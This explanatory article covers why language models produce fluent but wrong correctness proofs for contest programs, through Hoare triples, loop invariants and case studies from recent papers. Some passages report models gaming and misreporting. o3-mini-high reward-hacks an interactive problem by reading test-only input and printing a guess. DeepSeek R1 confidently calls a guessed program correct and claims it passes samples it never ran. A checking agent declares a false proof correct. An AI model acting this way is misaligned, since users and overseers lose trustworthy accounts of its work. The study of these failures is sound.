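# Fluent but wrong correctness proofs from language models on programming tasks

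## What a correctness proof must show, and where a problem's constraints enter it

A correctness proof is an argument that a program gives the right output on every input it may receive. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write programs on request and often add a justification, from a single sentence to a full proof. Many of these justifications are sound. Others read just as well but are wrong, because they omit a condition essential to the problem or rely on one that the problem doesn't guarantee. To judge what a fluent proof reveals about the model's grasp of the problem, a reader first needs to know what the proof must establish.

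### Contest problems, hidden tests and verdicts

Much of the research on the subject uses problems from programming contests. A contest problem is a short text that describes an input, states constraints that the input is guaranteed to satisfy, such as "all numbers are positive", and asks for an output. A contestant submits a program, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests and returns a verdict such as Accepted, Wrong Answer or Time Limit Exceeded. Wrong submissions carry a penalty, which is five minutes added to the contestant's time in an experimental daily series on the Japanese site AtCoder. After a contest the organisers usually publish an editorial, which explains a solution and why it is correct.

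Contest problems suit this question because each submission is right or wrong however convincing its explanation sounds, and the reason a correct one works usually fits on a page. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 584 contest problems, many of them from the site Codeforces. Expert testers there devise extreme inputs until every flawed solution they can think of fails. Contestants can also "hack" one another by submitting an input that breaks a correct-looking program, and every successful hack joins the final test set.

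A verdict is still only as reliable as the tests behind it. In *AutoCode*, Zhou and colleagues built a system that writes test suites automatically, and the verdicts from its suites matched the official ones about 99% of the time. An earlier method's verdicts matched less than 81% of the time, so roughly one in five was wrong.

Contest problems also state their assumptions, which ordinary software work rarely does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, give a small function that saves the location of a record's numbers, overwrites the record with zeros, and returns the first of those numbers. The function always returns zero if the record contains the numbers themselves, but it may not if the record contains only a pointer to numbers stored elsewhere. The code fragment leaves out the record's definition, so a model that answers that the function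 always returns zero has assumed one. In a contest problem, a reader can check such an assumption against the problem statement.

### The correctness triple

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact way to state what a proof about a program proves. Later writers moved the braces, and the usual form is now

{P} program {Q}

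which means: if the input meets P, then the output meets Q. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For a contest problem, P is the list of constraints and Q is the relation between input and output that the statement asks for. Together they make up the specification, which proof-checking software needs in a formal language. A counterexample is an input that meets P and for which the program's output fails Q. One is enough to refute the triple.

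A Hoare triple guarantees its result only if the program stops. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, and while y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, assuming only that the numbers are non-negative integers, that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y. The theorem is true even when y is 0, but in that case subtracting y leaves r unchanged and the loop runs forever, which a contest judge would report as Time Limit Exceeded. Contest programs therefore also need an argument about running time.

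A program that is correct under one precondition is also correct under any stricter one, by what Hoare calls a rule of consequence. For example, a program that is correct for all integers is correct for positive integers. The reverse does not hold, so a proof that assumes positive numbers does not show that the program is correct for arrays with negative numbers.

### Loop invariants and exchange arguments

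The number of passes through a loop can depend on the input, so a proof cannot follow them one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, which *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) defines as a statement that is true when the loop begins and, if true before a pass, is also true after it. When the loop stops, the invariant and the stopping condition are both true, and the prover chooses an invariant so that the two together imply the postcondition. In the division program, the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves r + y × q unchanged.

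Greedy algorithms, which make the best-looking choice at each step and never revise it, need a different proof method. Slides from the University of Illinois describe such algorithms as natural to come up with, often incorrect, and in need of a proof. The standard method is the exchange argument, which shows that any optimal solution can be changed into the greedy one, step by step, without getting worse.

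Suppose the task is to attend as many non-overlapping talks as possible, and the greedy rule is to take whichever available talk ends first. The proof starts with any best timetable and replaces its first talk with the one that ends first. The new talk ends no later than the old one, so it doesn't clash with any later talk, and the count stays the same. The proof then repeats this step for the remaining talks. The swap works only because every talk counts equally, a constraint that is easy to leave unstated. If the talk that ends first is worth 1 point and the one it replaces is worth 10, the swap loses 9 points.

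### A sound proof in full: the shortest stretch that reaches a target

The programming-education organisation CodePath poses this problem. Given an array of positive integers and a positive integer s, find the length of the shortest contiguous stretch whose sum is at least s, or return 0 if there is none. For [2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3] and s = 7 the answer is 2, from the stretch [4, 3].

Checking every stretch is correct but slow, because an array of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion stretches. The two-pointer method goes through the array only once.

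```
left = 0; total = 0; best = infinity
for right = 0, 1, ..., n-1:
    total = total + a[right]
    while total >= s:
        best = min(best, right - left + 1)
        total = total - a[left]
        left = left + 1
return best, or 0 if best is still infinity
```

The window is the stretch from `left` to `right`. Each pass adds one number on the right. While the window's sum is at least s, the program repeatedly records the window's length and drops its leftmost number. On CodePath's example, the recorded minimum goes from 4, for [2, 3, 1, 2], to 3, for [1, 2, 4], and then to 2.

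The invariant has three parts, all true after each pass of the outer loop:

- `total` is the sum of the window and is less than s.
- `best` is the length of the shortest qualifying stretch that ends at `right` or earlier, or infinity if there is none.
- For every position before `left`, the program has already recorded a qualifying stretch that starts there.

Before the first pass, the window is empty and its sum is 0, which is less than the target s **because s is positive**. The other two parts hold because no stretch has ended yet and no position lies before `left`.

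Now consider one pass, and any stretch that starts at some position i and ends at the current `right`.

- If i was already behind the window when the pass began, the program has recorded a qualifying stretch from i with an earlier end. The new stretch is longer, so it cannot improve `best`. Positivity plays no part.
- If the inner loop drops i during this pass, the program has just tested this very stretch, found that it qualifies and recorded its length. Positivity plays no part here either.
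- If i is still inside the window when the inner loop stops, the whole window falls short of s. The stretch from i is the window minus the numbers before i. **Because those numbers are positive**, removing them cannot raise the sum, and the stretch from i falls short too.

So `best` accounts for every stretch that ends at `right`. The inner loop stops because an empty window has sum 0 and **the target is positive**. After the last pass, `best` accounts for every stretch in the array, so it is the answer. Each pointer only moves forward, at most n times, so the sweep takes about 2n steps.

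The proof thus uses the positivity of the array only in the case where i is still in the window. (Zeros would do no harm there, so the proof only needs the numbers to be nonnegative.) If the program is run on [1, -2, 3] with s = 3, the running sums are 1, -1 and 2. None reaches 3, so the program returns 0 for "no answer", although [3] alone qualifies. On the last pass the window sums to 2, and removing 1 and -2 would raise the sum to 3, an increase the proof ruled out. The argument about speed doesn't depend on the sign of the numbers, so it still holds.

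If negative numbers are allowed, the problem needs another method. A solution in JuliaLang's *862. Shortest Subarray with Sum at Least K*, where values run from -100,000 to 100,000, uses a queue of positions and the running total up to each. In a related exercise, the National University of Singapore's *Tutorial 11* (2016) has students write a method whose time grows with the square of the array's length, then a faster one. It has them write a method that takes time proportional to the length only for the case where all the integers are positive.

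Tests do not always expose the difference. On the forum of the teaching site AlgoMonster, a programmer had used two pointers on a similar task whose example array contains -3. The program passed every test, and the programmer asked what was missing. Someone replied that the solution assumed positive numbers.

### The unused-premise rule

The example gives a way to check other arguments. If a claim is false without a premise, any argument for it that never uses the premise contains an error. Without the premise, the same argument would prove something false, which no valid argument from true statements can do, so some step does not follow. A reader can know this before finding the faulty step. The two-pointer program fails on the array [1, -2, 3], so every proof of it that does not use positivity is wrong.

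Mathematicians and teachers often use versions of this rule. One of the signs in Aaronson's 2008 blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, is that the approach would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false. His example is a proof that 3SAT, a logic problem with three terms per clause, takes exponential time. The argument would work just as well for 2SAT, the two-term version, which computers solve quickly. UC San Diego's *Techniques for Greedy Algorithms* (2023) reminds students that an exchange argument must use the criterion by which the algorithm chooses. An exchange argument that worked for any choice would prove every greedy algorithm correct.

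The rule applies only where the premise matters, and showing that it matters takes a counterexample. A proof can also mention a premise without using it, for example by opening with "since all numbers are positive" and still going wrong at the step that needs this fact. A step such as "extending the window only increases its sum" is harder to judge. It is true on the allowed inputs, but the proof gives no support for it, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the author overlooked positivity or thought it too obvious to state.

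The task in AtCoder's *Sales Target for Consecutive Intervals* is to count the consecutive stretches of a list whose sum is at least K, where all values are positive. The editorial DeepSeek V3 generated relies on the claim that extending a qualifying stretch to the right always gives another qualifying stretch, but it never mentions that the values are positive. Gemini 3.0 Flash's editorial derives the same claim from positivity, which it calls the crucial point. Both editorials' programs are correct on the inputs the problem allows. If negative values are allowed, DeepSeek's program can fail: for [1, -2, 3] and K = 3, it prints 0 instead of 1.

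### Validity, origin and grasp

A model can justify a program in its reasoning trace, which is the text it writes before its final answer, or in its final explanation, which is the text it presents with the program. Traces can be long. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced on average about 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem with its reasoning mode on and about 3,600 with it off. Readers can ask three questions about a justification in either place, and these are easy to confuse.

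Whether the argument is valid depends only on the text and the problem statement. A reader can assess this with the triple, the unused-premise rule and a search for counterexamples, without knowing who or what wrote the proof. Zheng and colleagues report that the models they tested often generated "confidently incorrect justifications", which is a finding about validity.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and a valid argument may not be faithful. Two pointers is a textbook technique, so a model could reproduce the program from familiar examples and add an explanation afterwards. The explanation, good or bad, would then have had no effect on the program. DeepSeek's editorial, which pairs a correct program with an incomplete argument, is consistent with this possibility but doesn't establish it. A reasoning trace comes before the final program and so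 could have shaped it, but the order alone is weak evidence that it did.

Furia and colleagues suggest that understanding a loop means understanding its invariant, and add that programmers who never learned the word may still rely on an intuitive version of the idea. By that standard, a model might understand why the two-pointer program needs positive numbers without writing a proof. It might also recite the proof above correctly and still submit the same program when the problem statement allows negative numbers.

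## How a plausible proof fails by dropping or inventing a condition

The appendix of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, by Zheng and colleagues, reproduces one wrong argument in full. It includes a contest problem, its official solution, and the reasoning trace, program and closing explanation that DeepSeek R1 produced for it. R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 justifies its program with a true statement, but the program gives wrong answers.

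### DeepSeek R1 and the smallest array

In Codeforces problem 2046B, the solver starts with an array of up to 100,000 positive integers. The only operation is to choose an element, add 1 to it, and move it to the back, and the solver can repeat this any number of times. For example, choosing the 5 in [3, 5, 1, 9] gives [3, 1, 9, 6]. The goal is to reach the lexicographically smallest array, the one with the smallest possible first element, then the smallest possible second element given that first one, and so on.

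No element needs to move more than once. A moved element's final place depends only on when it last moved, so any earlier move only raises its value. The problem is therefore to choose which elements to move. The rest stay at the front in their original order. The moved ones follow, each larger by 1, in whatever order the solver chooses to move them.

R1's program moves every element that has a smaller one somewhere to its right:

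```
for each position i, from left to right:
    if some later element is smaller than a[i]:
        add a[i] + 1 to moved
    else:
        add a[i] to kept
return kept, followed by moved in increasing order
```

The explanation ends with the claim that the approach works because the moved elements go to the end "in sorted order, which is lex smallest".

That is true once the set of moved elements is fixed. Let best(S) be the smallest array that results from moving exactly the elements in S. R1's sentence shows that the program computes best(S) correctly for the S it chooses, but the problem asks for the smallest best(S) over all possible S. The sentence would apply equally to a program that moves every element. On [1, 2, 3], that program returns [2, 3, 4], with all its moved elements in sorted order, although leaving the array unchanged gives a smaller result.

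The unused-premise rule catches this. R1's program makes its choice by checking for a smaller element to the right, but the reason R1 gives for the choice doesn't depend on that test. A reader can therefore reject the proof without knowing whether the program is wrong.

It is wrong, as [2, 1, 4] shows. The 2 has a smaller element to its right, so it moves and becomes 3. The 1 and the 4 have nothing smaller after them, so they don't move, and the result is [1, 4, 3]. Moving the 4 as well gives [1, 3, 5], which has a smaller second element.

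The 4 has to move because a 3 is now behind it. R1's rule compares each element only with the original elements to its right, not with those already moved. It lacks a condition to stop taking unmoved elements when the next one is larger than the smallest moved element. At that point, every element still in front of that smallest moved element must move too. Zheng and colleagues also trace R1's failure to a missing stopping condition.

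The repaired program adds one test, so an element stays only if no later element is smaller **and no element in `moved` is smaller**. To prove this correct, suppose the front of the answer is settled. Let v be the smallest element the program has not yet reached, and m the smallest in `moved`.

- If v ≤ m, then v should come next. Nothing smaller is available, and moving v would only make it larger.
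- If m < v, then m should come next. It can do so only if no unmoved element stands in front of it, so all the remaining elements must move.

R1 needed an argument of this kind, about which elements to move. It gave one about how to order them afterwards.

### The missing condition appears in R1's trace

Much earlier, partway through its trace, R1 had written the correct test, which was to move any element larger than the smallest one remaining, "including possible modified elements due to moves". The modified elements are the ones already moved and increased, so this test includes the stopping condition. It solves the problem when combined with sorting, but R1 dropped it, writing that it "may not be optimal" because a moved element grows.

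Later in the trace, the rule changes. An element now moves if a later one is smaller, with "original, not modified" specified in parentheses. This second version is wrong, though it differs from the first in little more than the words in parentheses. The final program uses it as its test.

Shortly before the final program, R1 also described a simulation with a queue. If the smallest element in the queue is at the front, the simulation takes it as the next element of the answer. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the front element and moves it to the back. Moved and unmoved elements share the queue, so the simulation compares them with each other and gets [2, 1, 4] right. The simulation is wrong because it can move the same element twice. R1 did not mention this error but objected to the simulation's speed, since the number of steps can grow with the square of the array's length.

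Working the methods through by hand on four small arrays gives:

| Array | R1's final program | R1's queue simulation | Smallest reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 1, 3] | [1, 3, 3] | [1, 3, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
| [2, 1, 4] | [1, 4, 3] | [1, 3, 5] | [1, 3, 5] |
| [1, 2, 2, 1, 4] | [1, 1, 4, 3, 3] | [1, 1, 3, 3, 5] | [1, 1, 3, 3, 5] |
| [5, 2, 1, 4] | [1, 4, 3, 6] | [1, 3, 5, 7] | [1, 3, 5, 6] |

So R1 had a correct choice of what to move and a single sorted pass over the moved elements, which together make a solution, but it had them at different times. Zheng and colleagues leave out several implementations that R1 tried between the queue simulation and the final program, so it's unclear whether R1 ever combined them.

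R1's tone changes more than the substance does. After describing the queue simulation, R1 cited "time constraints" and wrote that it would produce code that passes the samples "and hope it works". In the closing text, it called the final rule "the correct solution", wrote that the code passes all the samples, and explained why it works. Someone who reads only the closing text cannot tell that a guess preceded it.

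The claim about the samples (the example inputs and outputs in the problem statement) is also doubtful. The printed trace doesn't show R1 running its program on them. In R1's notes, the first sample is [2, 1, 3], with the answer [1, 3, 3]. The final program gets this right by luck, because the moved 2 becomes a 3 and ties with the 3 in front of it. If the last element were 4, the sample would be the counterexample above.

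In the notes, the second sample's array begins 1, 2, 2, 1 and its answer begins 1, 1. If a single 4 follows, as in the third row of the table, the program fails the sample and R1's claim is false. If a single number no larger than 3 follows, the program passes.

R1 was already likely to fail on this problem. The problem's difficulty rating is 1600, and Zheng and colleagues estimate R1's rating at 1442. In their model, a solver with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)), which is about 29% here. Models released since are much stronger, so this case is better evidence of how an argument can go wrong than of how often current models' arguments do.

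### Invented conditions

R1's explanation leaves out a condition, while other arguments add one that the problem doesn't contain. These can be logically the same mistake, since an argument that overlooks the case x < y in effect assumes x ≥ y. But a stated assumption is easier for a reader to catch than an omission, because the reader can compare it with the problem statement.

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had language models write an editorial for each problem before writing the program. For one contest, a medallist of the International Olympiad in Informatics annotated 22 of these editorials, 11 by R1 and 11 by OpenAI's GPT-5, without knowing which model had written which. Only one editorial badly misread the problem, by inventing a requirement.

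In the problem, "Chained Maimai Slides", each slide leads from one button to another. A chain is a sequence of slides in which each starts where the previous one ended and the last returns to the starting button. R1's editorial stated that the "selected edges must form an Eulerian subgraph", which it explained to mean that each node has as many incoming edges as outgoing ones. According to Hadhoud and colleagues, the problem implies no such requirement, and imposing it excludes valid solutions that consist of several separate cycles.

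Their diagnosis doesn't quite fit the sentence they quote. The equality R1 wrote down allows two separate cycles, since every node still has one edge in and one edge out. The stricter sense of "Eulerian" would exclude them, because it requires a single closed route that covers all the edges, so the edges must be connected. If the annotation is right about which solutions R1 excluded, the invented condition is connectedness. R1 would have introduced it by using the term "Eulerian", but its own explanation of the term leaves it out, so a reader who checked only the explanation would have missed it.

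A model can also keep an invented condition despite direct evidence against it. *MAS-Algorithm* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) divides the work on a contest problem among five agents, language models with separate jobs such as planning, coding and checking for errors. One of its problems involves a table of strings. Operation 1 adds a string, and operation 2 removes the duplicates and prints how many strings it removed. In the sample, the table starts with "play", "the", "pubg" and "game", then receives "game" and "pubg" again, and two uses of operation 2 should print 2 and 0.

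The numbers make sense if the table can hold duplicates. It would then contain six strings after the additions, the first clean-up would remove two, and the second would remove none. But the program stored the strings in a set, which ignores a string it already contains, and printed the size of the set, 4, both times.

The checking agent assumed throughout that adding an existing string has no effect. It quoted the instruction to print the number of strings removed, recalculated the sample repeatedly, and kept getting 4 and 4. The sample's expected output contradicted the agent's reading of the problem, but the agent eventually attributed the mismatch to the way the program read its input, and suggested that "the expected output in the sample might be incorrect". Its proposed replacement still used a set and printed the set's size.

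Sometimes a model invents a condition by assuming that code it hasn't seen follows common conventions. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan et al., 2025) studies an agent that answers questions about code. In one test, the agent had to decide whether two pieces of code were equivalent. One called `has_value()` on an object, and the other called `IsEmpty()`. The agent had not seen the definition of either function, but it declared the two pieces equivalent "based on common C++ programming patterns and standard library conventions", under which having a value and being empty are opposites.

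An object could hold a value that is itself an empty list, and both functions might then return true. The agent at least stated its assumption, so a programmer could check it against the two definitions. But even when Sistla and colleagues gave the agent those definitions, it still reasoned incorrectly about the two pieces of code.

A model can also state an invented condition while acknowledging that it will not hold. Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high an interactive problem in which the program had to discover a hidden expression, made of x's and minus signs, by asking the judge up to 500 questions. The model's program asked no questions and looked for the answer in its own input, because in "hack mode" the expression is "provided as extra input after the integer n". If it found nothing, it printed a fixed guess.

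The accompanying text calls this an acceptable "passing" solution, but also states that in a real contest a program would have to work out the expression by asking questions. In a second attempt, the model described its program as "almost certainly wrong on many hidden expressions". These texts state the problem's conditions correctly, so the false condition is weak evidence that the model misread them. Zheng and colleagues describe the first attempt as reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the task.

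### Dropped conditions

The editorials that Hadhoud and colleagues examined get the method wrong more often than they misread the problem. In "Arts and Computing Students", R1's editorial treats a constrained shift as free movement. Hadhoud and colleagues describe this step without quoting it, but a small example shows the same type of error. If the only permitted move is to take the first number of a row and put it at the end, [3, 1, 2] can become [1, 2, 3], but [2, 1, 3] can only become [1, 3, 2] or [3, 2, 1]. A proof that includes the step "now arrange the numbers in increasing order" has dropped the rule about moves. Even if every later step is valid, the proof may describe an arrangement that the permitted move can't produce.

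GPT-5's editorial for "Dependency Flood" omits one of the two quantities it needs for each node i of a network. The official solution defines both the length of the longest path that ends at i and the length of the longest path that starts from i. GPT-5 wrote only that "we propagate the accumulated value from the root downwards" and record the result at each node, which leaves out paths that start from the node. In the chain A → B → C, this calculation counts only the arrow into B and records 1 there, although the longest path through B has 2 arrows.

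The editorial's style doesn't reveal the error. It names the same general techniques as the official solution, and Hadhoud and colleagues use it as an example of why such agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. The annotator judged R1's editorial for the same problem equivalent to the official solution and easier to follow.

A dropped condition can leave the answers right and make the program too slow. In "Ficketts Conjecture for Polyominoes", the shapes are made of joined squares and are convex, which here means that they have no gaps along any row or column. On a board with m columns and n rows, the border of such a shape has at most a fixed multiple of m + n cells, and the official solution depends on this bound. R1's editorial correctly tries all rotations and positions, but for each one "we count the overlapping border cells by traversing the grid cell by cell". On a board of 1,000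 by 1,000, that means a million cells per position instead of a few thousand. The method would work equally well for non-convex shapes, which is a sign that it ignores a constraint. The unused-premise rule applies here to the claim about speed, because the correctness of the answers doesn't depend on convexity.

Xu and colleagues print a case in which the flawed step is a single equation. Two players, L and R, each choose a velocity from their own list, and the task is to find the greatest possible Manhattan distance between them after one second. Manhattan distance is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. The plan rests on this identity:

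|x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂| = max( (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂), (x₁ − y₁) − (x₂ − y₂) )

The formula looks standard, but it has only two of the four terms in the correct identity. The two terms on the right differ only in the sign of y₁ − y₂, so the larger of them equals (x₁ − x₂) + |y₁ − y₂|. That matches the left side only when x₁ ≥ x₂. When x₁ is smaller, the formula subtracts the horizontal distance instead of adding it. The missing terms are the negatives of the two on the right.

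In the problem's sample, L can choose (1, 3) or (−3, 2), and R can choose (2, 1) or (4, 2). L's x is smaller in every pairing, so the formula is wrong for all four. The most distant pair, (−3, 2) and (4, 2), is 7 apart, but the formula gives −7. The formula's highest value for any of the pairs is 1.

The checking agent noticed the discrepancy and concluded, after a long analysis, that the reasoning was flawed. It could then send back the plan for rethinking or only the program for repair, and it chose the repair. The new program was correct, using all four terms and printing 7, but the proof was still false because the plan kept the two-term identity. At the next check the agent called that identity the "key insight", declared both the reasoning and the program correct, and ended the process.

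Code questions outside contests produce similar omissions. Sistla and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models about a function that searches a string for a character. Its loop begins like this:

```
len = strlen(str)
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++)
```

The question was whether reading `str[i]` is safe if `str` is a proper string. In C++, such a string ends with a zero that `strlen` doesn't count. In several runs Gemini's answer was yes, on the grounds that the second test, `i < len`, stops `i` from running past the end, so the position read "will always be within the bounds of the string" or at its final zero. But C++ evaluates the two tests from left to right, so the program reads `str[i]` before it checks `i`. For the string "cat" and a start of 10, it reads position 10 before checking whether 10 is less than 3. Gemini's argument would be sound if the two tests were in the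 opposite order.

In other runs Gemini supplied the missing precondition, answering that the access is safe as long as `start` is "a valid starting index". Sistla and colleagues describe the access as unsafe whenever `start` is equal to or greater than `len`. This is slightly too broad, because position `len` holds the final zero and reading it is allowed, a point included in the correct answer they print.

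### The search for a missing-positivity case

The two-pointer proof in the previous section fails if it doesn't use the fact that the numbers are positive. The worked examples in *LiveCodeBench Pro* do not include a model's program that failed for this reason. DeepSeek V3's editorial for the AtCoder problem left out positivity, but its program was correct on every allowed input.

One problem in Zheng and colleagues' appendix gives a strip of cells, each with a positive number and the letter L or R. A move selects a segment that starts at an L and ends at an R, scores the sum of its numbers, and erases its letters. The official solution takes the widest available segment first, then the widest inside it, and so on, on the grounds that all the numbers are positive. Beside this solution, Zheng and colleagues link to a program by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that the judge rejected.

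They give no reason for the rejection, and it can't be inferred from the official solution. That solution identifies a fact on which a correct argument depends, but the program may have failed because it computed the sums or moved the pointers incorrectly. Forgetting to mention positivity would not by itself have made the program wrong. The problem guarantees positive numbers, so a model that took the widest segment out of habit would have written a correct program even if its proof omitted that condition.

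The closest documented case is another code question from Sistla and colleagues. A function receives a buffer `x`, its size `len` and a position `index`, and returns `x[index]` if `index < len` and 0 otherwise. The agent judged the access safe. Its explanation equates being "within the bounds of the buffer" with `index < len`, which checks only the upper bound. If `index` is −1 and `len` is 5, the test succeeds and the program reads memory before the start of the buffer. The argument works only if `index` is not negative, which neither the code nor the question guarantees. It also leaves out the possibility that `x` is null.

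In another run the agent listed both dangers, and Sistla and colleagues print that answer under the label "CORRECT". But the agent also wrote that `index < len` is true if `len` is negative and `index` is not, which is false. For example, if `index` is 2 and `len` is −3, `index` is greater than `len`. The verdict is still right, because a negative `index` does make the access unsafe.

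## How often failed programs rest on a wrong argument

A program can fail even when the argument for it is sound. The argument usually concerns a method, such as taking whichever talk ends first, and the program may implement that method incorrectly, for example with a loop that stops one step early. DeepSeek V3 showed the reverse on the AtCoder problem, where it gave an incomplete argument but a correct program. The number of failed programs therefore doesn't reliably show how many arguments were wrong, unless someone finds out why each program failed.

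### Failures of o3-mini and of human contestants

Zheng and colleagues collected the 584 problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro* as contests released them, before solutions or editorials appeared online. A team that included olympiad medallists then reviewed, line by line, 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. For each submission they recorded the verdict, whether the idea or the implementation caused the failure, and whether the program failed on the sample inputs in the problem statement.

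o3-mini made 34 more algorithm-logic errors than the humans, which Zheng and colleagues describe as genuine conceptual slips, and 25 fewer implementation-logic errors. The human count can't be below zero, so at least 34 of o3-mini's 125 failures (27%) involved a wrong method.

o3-mini also had 45 more programs that failed on the sample inputs. Part of the reason is that the contestants could run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini could not. A failure on a sample doesn't reveal whether the idea or the code was at fault, but it does mean that the problem statement itself contained a counterexample.

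The comparison covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often each group starts from a wrong idea. Both groups have exactly 125 failures, so a group with fewer failures of one kind must have more of another. Suppose that contestants and a model each start from a wrong idea in 100 of 1,000 attempts. Coding slips cause another 150 of the contestants' attempts to fail, but only 25 of the model's. Wrong ideas then cause 40% of the contestants' failures and 80% of the model's. In samples of 125 failures, wrong ideas would account for 50 of the contestants' failures and 100 of the model's, although both have wrong ideas equally often.

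Choosing humans with similar ratings removes part of this difficulty, since similar ratings imply roughly equal chances of solving a given problem. But contestants can resubmit, so a slip that takes two minutes to fix still leaves a failed submission, even if the contestant later solves the problem. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their human sample includes such submissions.

The models' results by topic also suggest that ideas were the main obstacle. Most models' ratings were below 1500 on greedy problems, game theory and problems that fit no standard technique. They did much better on problems that call for a known data structure. For example, o4-mini-high, a later OpenAI model, had a rating of 2495 on segment trees, a structure for answering questions about ranges of an array. A greedy problem is usually hard because the solver must find a rule that works and see why it works,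 while a segment-tree problem depends more on carrying out a known technique. All the models also did badly on problems that require splitting the input into cases, and the annotators often found missed edge cases in failed programs.

### No count of "confidently incorrect justifications"

The paper's abstract states that models often generate "confidently incorrect justifications", but the paper gives no count of them. Its labels cover verdicts, causes and sample failures, but not whether the model justified its program, whether the justification was wrong or how confident it sounded. The prompt was an instruction to implement a solution in C++, with no request for a justification.

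"Often" is not a measured rate, though it may be a fair impression from people who read many answers. The printed examples are mixed. R1's closing text on the smallest-array problem fits the description well, but o3-mini-high's two answers to the interactive problem do not, since both include an admission that the program falls short of a real solution.

The number of algorithm-logic errors can't replace the missing count either. It includes cases where a model submits a wrong method without explanation, and so writes no false justification. It also leaves out cases where the method is right but the code has a bug, even though the model may have written that the code passes all the samples.

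### Finding the cause by repairing the program

When a program contains several faults, a reader may blame the wrong one. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested suspected faults more directly in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*. They gave 80 problems from nine 2024 contests to DeepSeek R1, after excluding the hardest, and the judges accepted only 5 of its programs. When a failed program had several suspected faults, the annotators corrected it until the judge accepted it, then put the suspected faults back step by step to see which ones broke it.

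Design errors made up 28.6% of the total, including wrong algorithms (12.4%) and misunderstood requirements (10.6%). Errors at the edges of the input range made up another 15.5%. In one case of a misunderstood requirement, the problem asks for a permutation, a list in which no number repeats, but R1's program drops this condition and builds the list 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on.

The 12.4% figure for wrong algorithms, which looks low beside the results for o3-mini, can't be a share of the 75 failed programs, because that would be 9.3 programs. All five percentages in Wei and colleagues' summary fit a total of 161 errors, or about two per failed program. If that is the total, R1 made 46 design errors, including 20 wrong algorithms and 17 misunderstandings.

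The 46 design errors affected between 27% and 61% of the failed programs, depending on how they overlapped. The share is 61% if each error was in a different program, and 27% if they overlapped as much as possible, with no program having the same type twice. The paper's summary figures aren't enough to narrow this range.

### Giving the model a correct argument

Another way to find out how many failures come from a wrong argument is to supply a right one and see which failures disappear. Hadhoud and colleagues did this with 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. They had 19 models write one program per problem in each of three conditions:

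- The model saw only the problem statement.
- The model first wrote its own editorial, then wrote the program from it.
- The model received an editorial by the problem's setter or tester.

The table gives the share of problems solved.

| | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average, hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
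| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5, hardest third | 37.9% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |

GPT-5 failed 27 problems without an editorial and 14 with the expert's editorial, so a correct argument cut its number of failures by about half. The average model's failure rate fell from 76.8% to 62.3%, a reduction of only about a fifth.

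Hadhoud and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to implementation, reasoning that a model with an expert's editorial already has the right method and only needs to code it. R1's results don't fit this explanation well. R1 solved 38 problems with its own editorials, at least five of which were wrong, and 36 with the experts'. If the experts' editorials left only the coding to R1, it should have solved at least as many problems with them as with its own.

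A more likely explanation is that the experts wrote for experienced contestants. For example, in their editorial for "Arts and Computing Students", they call it "easy to see" that their greedy strategy is best and give no proof. A model may fail to follow such an argument, and the failure will then look like poor coding. Hadhoud and colleagues also gave models editorials written by stronger models, and some models solved more problems with these than with the experts' editorials.

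The averages for "no editorial" and "own editorial" are nearly equal, but some models' results changed considerably, in both directions. Eight models solved more problems after writing an editorial, ten solved fewer, and one solved the same number. R1 solved 14 more, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved 8 fewer. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a flawed editorial can commit a model to a bad plan.

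### Twenty-two editorials and their programs

The most direct evidence comes from 22 editorials by R1 and GPT-5, of which an olympiad medallist judged 15 correct and 7 incorrect. Five of the incorrect ones describe a wrong method, and the other two describe a correct method that is too slow. All but one of the 22, which included an invented requirement, had the crucial details of the task right.

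Of the 15 correct editorials, 12 led to accepted programs. The other three led to two programs that were too slow and one that crashed. None of the 7 incorrect editorials led to an accepted program.

The results for the two models separately show how much depends on the choice of denominator:

| | Incorrect editorials, of all editorials | Incorrect editorials, of those whose program failed |
|---|---|---|
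| DeepSeek R1 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Both | 7 of 22 (32%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

GPT-5's editorials were wrong less than half as often as R1's. GPT-5 also had fewer failures, so the share of failed programs with a wrong editorial was almost the same for both models.

These numbers are small and come from one contest and one expert. Even if the 10 failures were a random sample, 7 of 10 would be compatible with a true share from about 35% to 93%. The programs may also have influenced the expert's grading. In a comment on one correct editorial whose program was too slow, the expert mentioned an "implementation inefficiency", which suggests that the expert had seen at least some of the code.

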